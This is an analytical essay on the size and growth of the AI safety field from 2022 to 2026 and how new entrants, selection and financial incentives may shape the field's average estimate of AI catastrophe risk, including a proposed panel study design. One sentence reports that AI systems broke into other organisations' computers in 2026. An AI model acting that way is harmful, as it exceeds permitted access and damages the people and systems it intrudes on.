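By 2025, most people in the AI safety field had probably joined too recently to have been influenced by years of conversation with worried colleagues. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's size, estimated that it had about 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Even if nobody had left, 700 of the 1,100, or 64%, would have joined since 2022. The field's average risk estimate now depends more on these newcomers' beliefs than on those of earlier members.

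### Headcounts from 2022 to 2026

*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* also gives a figure of about 400 people for 2022, which is the geometric mean of three estimates. The estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on AI risk count as one.

| Basis of the 2022 estimate | Technical research | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 | 151 |
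| An estimate by Gavin Leech, adjusted for relevant academic work | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's estimate, slightly adjusted | 267 | 81 |

Estimates of the number of technical researchers differ threefold, and 80,000 Hours gave a 90% range of 200 to 1,000 for the total. McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, also mentions others' estimates of 100 to 200 full-time technical researchers. The field could have grown much faster or slower since then than the headline numbers indicate.

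McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people did technical work in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 worked in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. McAleese guessed each organisation's headcount intuitively after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work. The fivefold growth in non-technical work is probably too high, because the newer count includes more organisations. In that count, non-technical work grows by about 30% a year, which implies about 230 people in 2022. That could be too many, since McAleese assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff.

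The 2025 total is more likely too low than too high. One reader noticed that McAleese's newer figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the current technical count might be missing a third to a half of the field. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number working on the most important AI risks at "a few thousand", because many of them work for organisations that don't call their work AI safety. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands rather than tens of thousands work on misalignment, and says the organisation has commissioned newer estimates but not published them.

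Nobody appears to have published a full count for 2026. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Comparing 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand with the 2022 figure of 400 would exaggerate the growth, because the 2022 figure used a narrower definition.

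The definition of the field also affects its average p(doom). In 2022, 80,000 Hours counted only work aimed at existential risk, which leaves out people who do similar research for other reasons. One commenter objected that some of the excluded work is technically indistinguishable from the work it counted. If many of the people who took up safety research after 2022 don't think much about extinction, a narrow count will make the field look smaller and more worried than a broad one.

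### Where the newcomers work and where they came from

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the version of the list on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a number for each organisation. Sorting the organisations by type of employer, after leaving out three closed groups and a duplicate entry, gives roughly these shares.

| Employer | Technical | Non-technical | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
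| Large AI companies | 15% | 4% | 10% |
| Universities | 21% | 11% | 17% |
| Government bodies | 8% | 17% | 12% |
| Charities, start-ups, training programmes and others | 56% | 68% | 61% |

The company share is almost certainly too low. The list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, which surprised one reader, and no policy staff from Anthropic. The university share could be wrong in either direction. An academic who commented on the post thought it missed many safety researchers at universities. An employee of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought only about a quarter of them should count. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations linked to effective altruism.

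By McAleese's figures, non-technical staff grew from a quarter of the field to nearly half. This group probably includes both the least and the most worried people in the field. The European AI Office is the largest non-technical employer on the list, with 50 people, and a lawyer there can enforce rules on AI without expecting a catastrophe. The list also includes 20 people at Pause AI and ten at ControlAI, which both campaign against building superhuman AI.

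These figures show where people work now, but not what they did before, and nobody seems to have published the share who changed career. MATS invites applications from technical researchers with no machine learning experience and from specialists in national security, cybersecurity and biosecurity, but doesn't say how many it accepts. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd says that the median MATS fellow is 27, about 15% of fellows already have doctorates and 20% don't yet have a first degree. Many fellows are therefore old enough to have had another job, but few can have had a long career before MATS.

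### Surveys of AI authors and safety workers

AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were the same as in 2016 and 2022. A wider invitation raised the sample from 738 people in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts reports that the median probability of extinction or something similarly bad has been at least 5% in every published round. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes of advanced AI was the same in 2016 and 2023.

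The median can stay at 5% even when opinions change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If a quarter of respondents answer exactly 5%, the share who answer below 5% can fall from 49% to 26% without changing the median.

The series also stops just before the period of interest. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. None appear to have come out since. The 2026 survey that Sandle reported can't extend the series, because its questions were about slowing AI development, not probabilities.

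There is no comparable series for safety workers. Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* from 2021 had medians of 20% and 30% on its two questions, and the Summit survey of February 2026 had a median of 25%. The field's median estimate therefore rose or fell by five points, depending on which 2021 question is used.

Neither subtraction is valid. Bensinger wrote mostly to staff at six organisations and asked about a drastic loss of the future's value, while the Summit's organisers asked a group of leaders about extinction or permanent disempowerment. A future in which people survive and govern themselves but waste most of their opportunities could count in the first survey but not the second. The Summit survey is also a poor way to detect the effect of newcomers, since few people become leaders within three years of joining a field.

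### What growth alone could do

Suppose a field of 400 people with a mean p(doom) of 30% gains 1,000 members with a mean of 20%, and nobody leaves or changes their mind. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured newcomers' estimates separately. The newcomers make up 71% of the enlarged field, so the entry term in the three-term identity is 0.71 × (20 − 30), or about −7 points, and the mean falls to about 23%. If everyone's estimate equaled their group's mean, the median would fall from 30% to 20%.

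For the field's mean to stay at 30%, the original 400 would have to raise their own average from 30% to 55%. A survey that found 30% at both dates would then suggest that nothing had changed, even though every long-standing member might have become far more alarmed.

Growth doesn't necessarily lower a field's average estimate, however. In the graded model of self-selection, each extra unit of log-odds in a person's p(doom) doubles their chance of joining. If new funding triples everyone's chance of joining, the field gets three times as many recruits with the same range of beliefs, and the average doesn't change. The average falls only if belief has less effect on who joins. If each unit multiplied the chance of joining by 1.5 instead of 2, the median recruit's p(doom) would drop from 19% to 11%.

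After 2022, belief in AI risk probably became less important in people's decisions to join the field. Before ChatGPT, someone who went into AI safety usually had to accept low pay and explain an unusual career to their family. By 2025 they could join a government institute or a well-funded company team, jobs that would also appeal to people who were only moderately worried. Newcomers' risk estimates may have been lower on average, but this is a guess, because the early field also included people who simply enjoyed the mathematics.

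### Forces in the other direction

Events may have raised the estimates of people who were already in the field. In 2026 AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, and that September several established researchers spoke publicly about high risks. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano "now sees" a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

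People can hold an estimate long before they state it publicly. Jacob Coxon wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear elsewhere. If so, the wave of warnings after his resignation may have changed what people were willing to say more than what they believed.

Some evidence also suggests that established members' views had been fairly stable until then. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Kidd in an interview around the start of 2026 that he was surprised by how little people's p(doom)s had moved. He said that people with very high estimates had kept them and that people who had never worried still didn't. This is one interviewer's impression, and David Dalrymple's large drop that January is an exception. Kidd said that language models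 had turned out safer to deploy than many people expected five or ten years earlier, though he thought this could be the calm before the storm. Some of the evidence that long-standing members saw before the summer of 2026 was therefore reassuring.

Worried newcomers from AI companies could also offset the dilution. In the example above, if 100 of the 1,000 newcomers came from companies and had a mean of 40%, the field's mean would be about 24% instead of 23%. Keeping it at 30% would take 500 such newcomers. Most company employees who voice alarm don't join the field, because their main work is still building AI.

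### Bengio and Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known academics who became worried about AI late in their careers. They did much of the early work on neural networks, and Field cites both as prominent researchers who now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. That month he and Bengio signed the statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit safety laboratory, which McAleese lists as having ten staff.

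Selection by the field can't explain why these two became worried, because they had built their careers elsewhere and had little to gain from changing their minds. They are therefore better evidence of persuasion than someone who read about AI risk at 19 and then applied for a fellowship. But they are also famous because they changed their minds, and two examples don't show how many of their colleagues considered the same arguments without becoming worried.

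Even converts like these may lower the field's average estimate when they join. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates, including Bengio's at 20% and Hinton's at 10–20%. Five people on the list who worked on AI risk before 2022 gave much higher estimates: Christiano at 46%, Holden Karnofsky at 50%, Dan Hendrycks above 80%, Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. A professor whose estimate rises from 1% to 15% has become far more worried, but would still lower the average of a group whose mean is 30% by joining it.

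The list only loosely fits the idea that later arrivals are less pessimistic. The estimates come from different years and use different definitions of doom, and people are more likely to quote a 99.9% estimate than a 12% one. The list also gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who worked on safety long before 2022.

### Whether the old core kept its influence

A field's public message depends on who leads it as well as on how many people it has. If the original 400 people in the example had two-thirds of the influence, the average estimate would be about 27% when weighted by influence, compared with 23% by headcount. Newcomers could then outnumber the original group without much changing what outsiders hear.

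Kidd's description of research teams suggests that early members have disproportionate influence. The people who invent new lines of research, such as Christiano, typically lead organisations they founded, while most people in the field run experiments within those lines. Senior staff are so scarce that one manager in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. Kidd says the team is tripling in size each year, so each experienced researcher may guide many new ones.

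Established researchers also choose many of the newcomers. MATS has about 100 mentors for each group of about 120 fellows. Its 446 alumni at the time of Kidd's interview equaled 40% of McAleese's figure of 1,100 for the field, though not all of them work in it. MATS mentors tend to choose applicants who rank AI risks as MATS does, so recruits who enter this way may resemble the old core more than people who join through a government job do.

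MIRI, the most pessimistic part of the old core, now makes up a smaller share of the field. It had 17 of the roughly 117 people on Bensinger's 2021 mailing list, or about 15%. McAleese lists only five people at MIRI in 2025, all in advocacy. That seems too few for an organisation planning to spend over $6 million that year, but even 30 would be less than 3% of the field. Bensinger chose only a handful of organisations, so the comparison exaggerates the decline but probably gets its direction right.

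The field's main strategy has also moved away from MIRI's view. Kidd says most of the money and people now go towards using AI systems to speed up alignment research. A strong camp of critics thinks this can never work because any AI good enough to help would already be dangerous. Kidd specified money and people because he thought a count of posts on LessWrong, the field's best-known forum, might give a different answer. Anyone who judges the field's beliefs from that forum may therefore overestimate the share of its staff who are pessimists.

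## Panel and cohort studies of risk estimates

The surveys before and after 2022 can't show how newcomers changed the field's average, because each had different respondents. The three-term identity splits a change in a group's mean into the effects of people changing their minds, joining and leaving. A study's design determines which of these effects it can measure.

| Design | Who answers | What it can measure |
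|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-section | A fresh sample at each date | The total change, with all three terms mixed |
| Matched panel | The same people at both dates | Changed minds among people who answered twice |
| Entry cohort | Recruits, starting before their first job in the field | What they believed on arrival, and how that changed |

### When two designs disagree

The AI Impacts surveys are repeated cross-sections. In 2022, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so many researchers probably changed their minds. Grace and colleagues report that inviting authors from more venues in 2023 had no notable effect on opinion, but the authors at any one conference also change from year to year.

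An earlier study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), surveyed a new sample of AI researchers in 2019 and recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. The cross-sections suggested that forecasts had barely changed, moving from 2058 to 2060. But among the 49 people whose answers could be matched across the two surveys, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076.

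The 14-year shift could be chance, since it comes from only 49 people. The fresh sample also had an easier definition of human-level AI than the 2016 respondents, which could have hidden a move towards later dates. Zhang and colleagues also asked about risk, and the median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. They pooled the matched group with the fresh sample for that question, so the result doesn't show whether anyone's risk estimate changed.

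### Time in the field, date and cohort

An entry cohort study would record recruits' p(doom) before they start work and again every year, to measure how working in the field changes their estimates. Those estimates could change because of time spent in the field (usually called an age effect) or because of events that affect everyone (a date effect). People who join in different years may also arrive with different views (a cohort effect). Data from inside the field can't separate all three effects, because a person's time in the field always equals the survey date minus the date they joined.

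Suppose surveys find these mean estimates:

| Joined in | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| 2025 | | 22% | 24% |
| 2026 | | | 24% |

Perhaps news about AI raises everyone's estimate by two points a year. Or perhaps news has no effect, each year in the field adds two points, and each year's recruits arrive two points more worried than the last. Both explanations fit every number in the table, and so does any mixture of them. If a is years in the field, t the survey date and c the joining date, then a − t + c = 0, so for any number k

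αa + βt + γc = (α + k)a + (β − k)t + (γ + k)c.

In the news explanation, β = 2 and the other two slopes are zero. Setting k = 2 turns it into the other explanation without changing any prediction. Only steady trends have this problem, so a jump in every cohort's estimate in the same month would still be visible as a date effect.

To separate the effect of news from the effect of membership, researchers have to make an assumption, and the most useful one is probably that news affects members and similar outsiders equally. Suppose successful and unsuccessful applicants to a fellowship both start with an average risk estimate of 22%, and two years later the successful ones average 30% and the others 26%. On this assumption, news accounts for four points of the successful applicants' eight-point rise, and membership for the other four. The assumption could fail at AI companies, where successful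 applicants may hear news about unreleased models before unsuccessful ones do. Some of the rise attributed to membership could then be due to news.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best example of a panel on AI is LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its first three waves included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of roughly monthly surveys, and accurate forecasters can win prizes.

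In mid-2025 LEAP asked its panel to forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. LEAP repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the mean levels.

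| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 panel members, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Two cross-sections would have shown a small overall rise, but not that about a quarter of the panel had changed their forecasts by more than one level, in nearly equal numbers up and down. The gap between experts and superforecasters also shrank by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, whereas experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had hardly changed their forecasts of AI risk.

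Some of the large moves may be noise, since people who have forgotten last year's answer may give a different one without having learned anything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the subject, says that questioning one panel repeatedly should help separate real changes of mind from noise. This takes at least three waves. If people's answers only vary randomly around fixed views, answers two years apart will differ no more than answers one year apart, whereas lasting changes of mind will make the differences grow with time.

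The question was about impact, so a higher forecast is only weak evidence of a higher risk estimate. Someone could move from level 8 to level 9 because they now expect AI to cure most diseases, or because they now expect it to kill most people. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

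The Forecasting Research Institute has not published a second set of answers from the same people to the catastrophe questions that LEAP asked in May and June 2026. The project is due to run until 2028, so there is time to repeat them. The 2026 answers would make a good baseline because they came before that summer's break-ins by AI systems and the public warnings in September.

Combining LEAP's slow-progress and rapid-progress forecasts into one estimate also requires knowing how likely panellists think each scenario is, which LEAP has not measured well. On the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal pointed out that LEAP asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A panellist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer 36%. That answer would change if they lost faith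 in the panel's judgement, even if their view of AI stayed the same. The institute corrected its report's description of the result but defended the format on the grounds that forecasts of a vote can be scored. titotal suggests also asking directly how likely each scenario is.

Experts with ties to effective altruism were also overrepresented among LEAP's respondents. By a deliberately broad definition, 28% of the experts who responded had such ties, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight, the overall results hardly changed. But the early questions were mostly about AI's capabilities and uses, and ties to effective altruism would probably matter more for questions about catastrophe.

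### When panel members drop out

Panels also lose members, and the losses can look like changes of mind. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed 23 people with yearly interviews about AI in museums, and 19 remained by the fourth round. Resistance to AI seemed to soften, but the group's only two collection researchers had left, and one of them had been among the strongest critics. According to the study, their departure may explain part of the softening, and the yearly interviews may have made people pay more attention to AI, a problem called panel conditioning.

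Short online panels can lose participants quickly. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults in late September 2026, and about half remained eight weeks later. Participants earned less than a dollar per survey, while LEAP pays experts about $167. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's expert completions fell by 23% after the first wave and by 4% after the second. The 23% figure may be too high, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts in the second wave, which is 82% of everyone who took part in any of the first three.

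The 264 matched people are about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters in those early waves, so the comparison may omit up to a third of those who answered in 2025. If it omits a third of the experts, an average fall of 0.4 levels among them would cancel the 0.20 rise among the rest.

Dropout doesn't always distort a panel's results. The British Election Study tested its internet panel by recruiting a large fresh sample. After weighting, 46.7% of the fresh sample and 46.5% of the full sample would have voted to stay in the European Union. The study still advises caution with people who have answered very many waves.

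### Weights and bounds

The usual correction for attrition gives more weight to respondents who resemble those who left. Suppose 200 researchers answer a first survey. 100 put p(doom) at 5% and 100 put it at 35%, for a mean of 20%. A year later, 50 of the first group reply and average 7%, while 80 of the second group reply and average 33%. The mean of these 130 answers is 23%, so the researchers seem to have become more worried.

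People in the low group had a 50% chance of staying in the study, so each of their answers counts 1/0.5 = 2 times. Those in the high group had an 80% chance, so each of their answers counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. Both groups again represent 100 people, and the weighted mean is 20%. The apparent rise occurred entirely because more people in the low group dropped out.

Analysts estimate each person's chance of staying in the survey from details such as their earlier answers, job and age, and have to choose which of these to include. *Six Alternative Weights that Adjust for Attrition* (Morgan and Lee, 2020) offers six sets of weights for a single American survey. All such weights assume that people who dropped out changed their minds in the same way as similar people who stayed. That would be wrong for a researcher who lowers their p(doom) after the first survey, loses interest in the subject and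 therefore ignores the second.

Worst-case bounds avoid this assumption. In the example, all 70 missing people could now be at 0% or all at 100%, so the true mean must be between 15% and 50%. That range is certain but too wide to be very useful. Assuming that none of the missing people moved by more than ten points narrows it to between 17% and 23%. Readers who think ten points is too low can substitute their own limit.

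A related check is to calculate how different the missing people would have to be to overturn a result. Estimates rose by 6.4 points among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares matched at Harvard. The 40 who answered only before the talk would have had to lower their estimates by 14 points on average to cancel that rise. Only six of the 89 lowered theirs at all, so this is unlikely unless the talk itself made people drop out.

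### People who never answer

Weighting for dropout relies on people's first answers, so it can't correct for people who never answered. The best-documented attempt to account for them is AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which invited about 20,000 researchers and got answers from 15%. Worst-case bounds are useless here because the true median would be 0% if the other 85% all thought the risk was zero, and 100% if they were all certain of doom. Any defence of the survey's 5% median therefore has to rely on indirect checks.

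Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so at most 5% can have given up at the questions about extinction because they were unconcerned. AI Impacts calculates that even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the question, the true median would be at what is now the 45th percentile, where the answer is still 5%.

People could also have declined because they guessed what the survey was about. The invitation described its topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before having to answer, and only the third mentioned extinction.

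The most persuasive check uses the answers of people with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest, so an influx of safety enthusiasts can't explain the median.

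Comparisons of people who replied with those who didn't are less conclusive. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher risk estimates, so their low response rate probably reduced the overall estimate. An earlier round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), compared 406 respondents with 399 people who hadn't replied. It found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country, but could not rule out differences in traits it hadn't measured.

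Opinion is one of those traits, and even a modest effect of opinion on replying would skew the results. Suppose half of all researchers put the risk at 5% or more, and 18% of them reply, compared with 12% of the other half. The overall response rate is 15%, as in the real survey, but 60% of the replies come from the more worried half. The check on people who had thought little about the subject might not reveal this, because a researcher who considers all talk of superhuman machines silly has probably thought little about it and may also ignore a survey on the future of AI.

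The checks also support the median more strongly than the mean. If one respondent in 20 had taken part only out of enthusiasm for safety and estimated 70%, removing these respondents would lower the mean from 16.2% to 13.4%, while the median could easily stay at 5%. AI Impacts has shown that enthusiasts did not create the 5% figure and that dropout during the survey hardly affected it, but not that the 85% who did not respond would give the same answer. It acknowledges that some bias probably remains.

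As a better test, AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers. Asking again may not be enough. Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails urging a small random sample of non-respondents to take their older survey of AI experts, which appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), but few replied.

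### A study of the AI safety field

A study that could measure all three terms would need several groups of people.

| Group | People answering at the start | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants to fellowships and training grants | 520 | Entry selection, and what joining adds |
| People already in the field | 400 | Changed minds and exit |
| Machine-learning researchers outside the field | 300 | The effect of news on everyone |

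Recruiting 400 members would take about 1,050 invitations at the 38% response rate of Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey. That is nearly everyone in McAleese's count for 2025, so the study should invite the whole field, including advocates and policy staff, and record each person's type of work so that readers can apply a narrower definition. It should also add a sample of new staff every year, because engineers whom AI companies hire directly never apply to a fellowship.

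Applicants should give their first estimates after the application deadline but before they hear the result. A team independent of the programmes should collect the estimates and promise never to show them to admissions staff. Otherwise, applicants will give the answers they think a safety programme wants. Many applicants will already have spent years reading about AI risk, so the study should also recruit some people from short introductory courses.

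If 120 of the 520 applicants join the field and individual changes have a standard deviation of ten points, the difference in average change between those who join and those who don't will have a standard error of about one point. Losing a quarter of each group would raise the standard error to 1.2 points, so a membership effect of three points would still be detectable. Comparing people just above and just below the admission cut-off would be safest, though it would leave a smaller sample.

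The study should survey participants every six months for four years. Longer gaps would miss people who change their minds and leave between surveys. A random tenth should answer only the first and last surveys, which would reveal any panel conditioning, meaning changes in people's answers caused by repeated surveying. At $100 a survey, payments would total about $1.1 million if everyone answered every survey they were sent.

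The main question should repeat the first wording that Grace and colleagues used, so that the answers can be compared with those of published AI researchers. Separate questions should ask about extinction and about a permanent loss of control that people survive, because AI Impacts admits that its combined question doesn't show which outcome respondents have in mind. Including LEAP's catastrophe questions, and asking for a plain probability for each of its progress scenarios, would provide another comparison. The wording must stay the same throughout the study, even if someone later finds a fault in it. The whole survey should take about 15 minutes, to limit the burden on participants. The *Attrition Research Review* (2026) from NIMLAS, a network that studies long-running surveys of ageing, lists this burden and the frequency of surveys among the factors associated with dropout.

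The study should define leaving in advance, for example as spending less than half of one's working time on reducing AI risk. At the start, participants would give a personal email address, a second contact and permission to check their public job profiles. The exit term in the identity depends only on who left and what they believed at the earlier date, so the study could calculate it even if the people who left never reply again.

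Even so, measuring exit would take several years. If 10% of the 400 members leave each year, and estimates vary as widely as they did at the 2026 Summit, the difference between leavers' and stayers' original estimates will have a standard error of four points after one year and 2.5 after four. A true difference of six points would be hard to detect in the first year but fairly clear by the fourth. Such a difference would raise the field's mean by only about 0.6 points a year, so exit would have to be much more selective to produce a large gap quickly.

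The study would need to survey leavers about their beliefs, and those who have lost interest are the least likely to reply. It could offer a random half of leavers $100 to respond and the other half $300. If the $300 group replied more often and gave lower risk estimates, the leavers who didn't reply for $100 were probably less worried than those who did.

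## Telling selection apart from incentives

A panel study could show that people's risk estimates rise after they join the AI safety field without showing why. Recruits hear new arguments and make friends who are worried about AI, but they also start earning their living from the problem. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, suspects that this income matters. In his letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he asks why well-informed people warn of human extinction and answers that "there are incentives for doomsaying".

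Under the selection hypothesis, people form their estimates before they take the job, and the estimates don't depend on it. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 30% would have put it at 30% as a software engineer at a bank. Under the incentive hypothesis, the same researcher would give a higher figure on the same evidence if high estimates started to bring more pay, funding or status, either because they had come to believe it or because it was useful to say.

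Money can also change a group's average risk estimate without changing anyone's mind, by affecting who stays. Suppose a charity employs 60 researchers who put the risk at 30% and would work for $80,000, and 60 who put it at 10% and would leave if they earned less than $250,000. At a salary of $300,000, everyone stays and the mean is 20%. If the charity cuts pay to $150,000, the less worried half leaves and the mean rises to 30%, although the incentive hypothesis would predict a fall. Better offers elsewhere can have the same effect as a pay cut. In *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher, and think such sums might make experts on modest salaries reconsider their careers.

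A single survey of people in their current jobs can't separate these explanations. The gap Field found between safety researchers and other AI experts would look the same if worried people had chosen safety work, if safety work had made people worried, or if industry pay had made the other experts complacent.

### Do safety careers reward high estimates?

In an online discussion of the 2022 forecasting tournament, one commenter wrote that safety workers have huge financial and status incentives to exaggerate the danger. Another replied that anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find many better careers. The first commenter answered that safety workers' job security and standing depend entirely on the risk being high. Others objected that people with these skills can easily find other work, and that the argument is too easy to reverse, since AI developers profit when people think the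 risk is low.

Safety work in 2026 pays too well to count as a poor route to wealth. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertises a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, plus shares. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and a job board lists $286,000 to $503,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. Newcomers earn far less. MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month, an annual rate of $76,800, with free housing and meals. Even that is more than the roughly $50,000 that Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates for a postdoctoral researcher in AI.

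But the size of the incentive depends on what the same person could earn elsewhere. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, a job making models more capable, starts at the same $350,000 and goes up to $850,000. Epoch AI estimates that most researchers at the leading companies receive around $1 million in total compensation, and the most sought-after receive more than $30 million. An engineer who could do either kind of work therefore has no financial reason to prefer safety, while a policy analyst who earns $150,000 at a safety charity and could earn $80,000 elsewhere does. If incentives drive belief, people with poor alternatives should be slower to lower their risk estimates than colleagues who could easily leave. Nobody seems to have checked this, and a comparison would have to account for differences in training between engineers and policy analysts.

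These jobs depend on somebody thinking that the risk is worth paying to reduce, which could be true even at 2%, so it is also too strong to say that they depend on high risk. In its advertisement for alignment work, Anthropic asks for some familiarity with safety research and concern about AI's effects, but not for any particular estimate. One person who works on AI governance has written that they took the job when they badly needed one, and that they remain sceptical of the risk. The financial incentive is therefore mainly to avoid concluding that the risk is negligible, and it gives someone whose estimate is 20% little reason to raise it to 60%. People could gain status from the higher figure, because journalists and colleagues notice bold estimates, but we can't test that by looking at salaries.

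### Commercial pressure in both directions

AI companies can profit from either high or low estimates of AI risk. A warning that a model could end civilisation also advertises the model's power to investors, and safety rules may burden small competitors more than large ones. But alarm can also put off customers and bring restrictions on the company's own products.

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* criticizes a financial incentive to understate the danger: nearly all AI company staff, including those who judge whether new models are safe, own shares that would probably lose value if their employer stopped releasing models. If halting a release cut the share price by a fifth, an evaluator with $2 million in shares would lose $400,000. A METR employee has no shares in METR, because it is a non-profit.

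A critic can blame hype for every high risk estimate and share prices for every low one, and no estimate could prove the critic wrong. To test the incentive hypothesis, a researcher has to say beforehand whether each person's financial incentives favor high or low estimates. The predictions below are for a safety job that rewards high estimates.

| Comparison | If selection explains the high estimates | If incentives do |
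|---|---|---|
| Before and after joining | No change | Higher after joining |
| Narrow winners and narrow losers of a fellowship | The same | Winners higher |
| In the job and after leaving | No change | Lower after leaving |
| Anonymous and public statements | The same | Public ones higher, if people knowingly exaggerate |
| Before and after a rise in funding | Same people, same estimates | Same people, higher estimates |

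If money's only effect is to determine who can afford to stay, the results should match the selection column, as long as researchers keep tracking the people who leave.

### Before and after joining

Stock analysts are a useful comparison because before-and-after estimates from safety programmes are lacking. Analysts' published opinions tend to be too favourable, and according to Stanford University, McNichols and O'Brien traced some of this optimism to selection. Analysts start covering a company when their information about it is good and drop it when the information is bad, so their last report rarely includes the bad news. Companies that analysts had just added earned a higher return on equity than those they already covered, and companies they dropped earned a lower one. The analysts' choices therefore reflected real information, and a worried person's choice to join AI safety might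 too.

Analysts also have incentives to be optimistic. Hong and Kubik found that, after accounting for accuracy, analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job. This gives analysts a reason to exaggerate, but it also means that firms promote people who were already optimists, so rewards can cause selection as well as distort beliefs. Hong and Kubik also cite a survey in which about 30 investment professionals favoured conflicts of interest over selection as the explanation, though 30 opinions are weak evidence about causes, even from people who know the business well.

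Analysts learn within months whether their earnings forecasts were right. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters have no clearly correct set of past events to compare an AI catastrophe with, so they have to choose one by intuition. If that is right, experience will do little to correct a p(doom) that someone's income has pushed too high or too low.

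The best baseline is an estimate from before the person considered working in the field, because someone who wants a fellowship may talk themselves into a higher p(doom) while preparing the application. Their estimate would then be high before they joined and stay high, which looks like selection although an incentive caused it. Even with that baseline, a later rise could come from persuasion or news rather than pay.

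### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Comparing fellows with everyone else mixes the effect of the fellowship with the beliefs that got them in. A regression-discontinuity design avoids this by using an admission score. Applicants just above the cut-off should be almost identical to those just below it, so if average belief jumps at the cut-off, the likely cause is admission or something that followed from it. Some winners decline their places and some losers get in anyway, so the analyst calculates

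effect of taking part = jump in average belief / jump in the share taking part.

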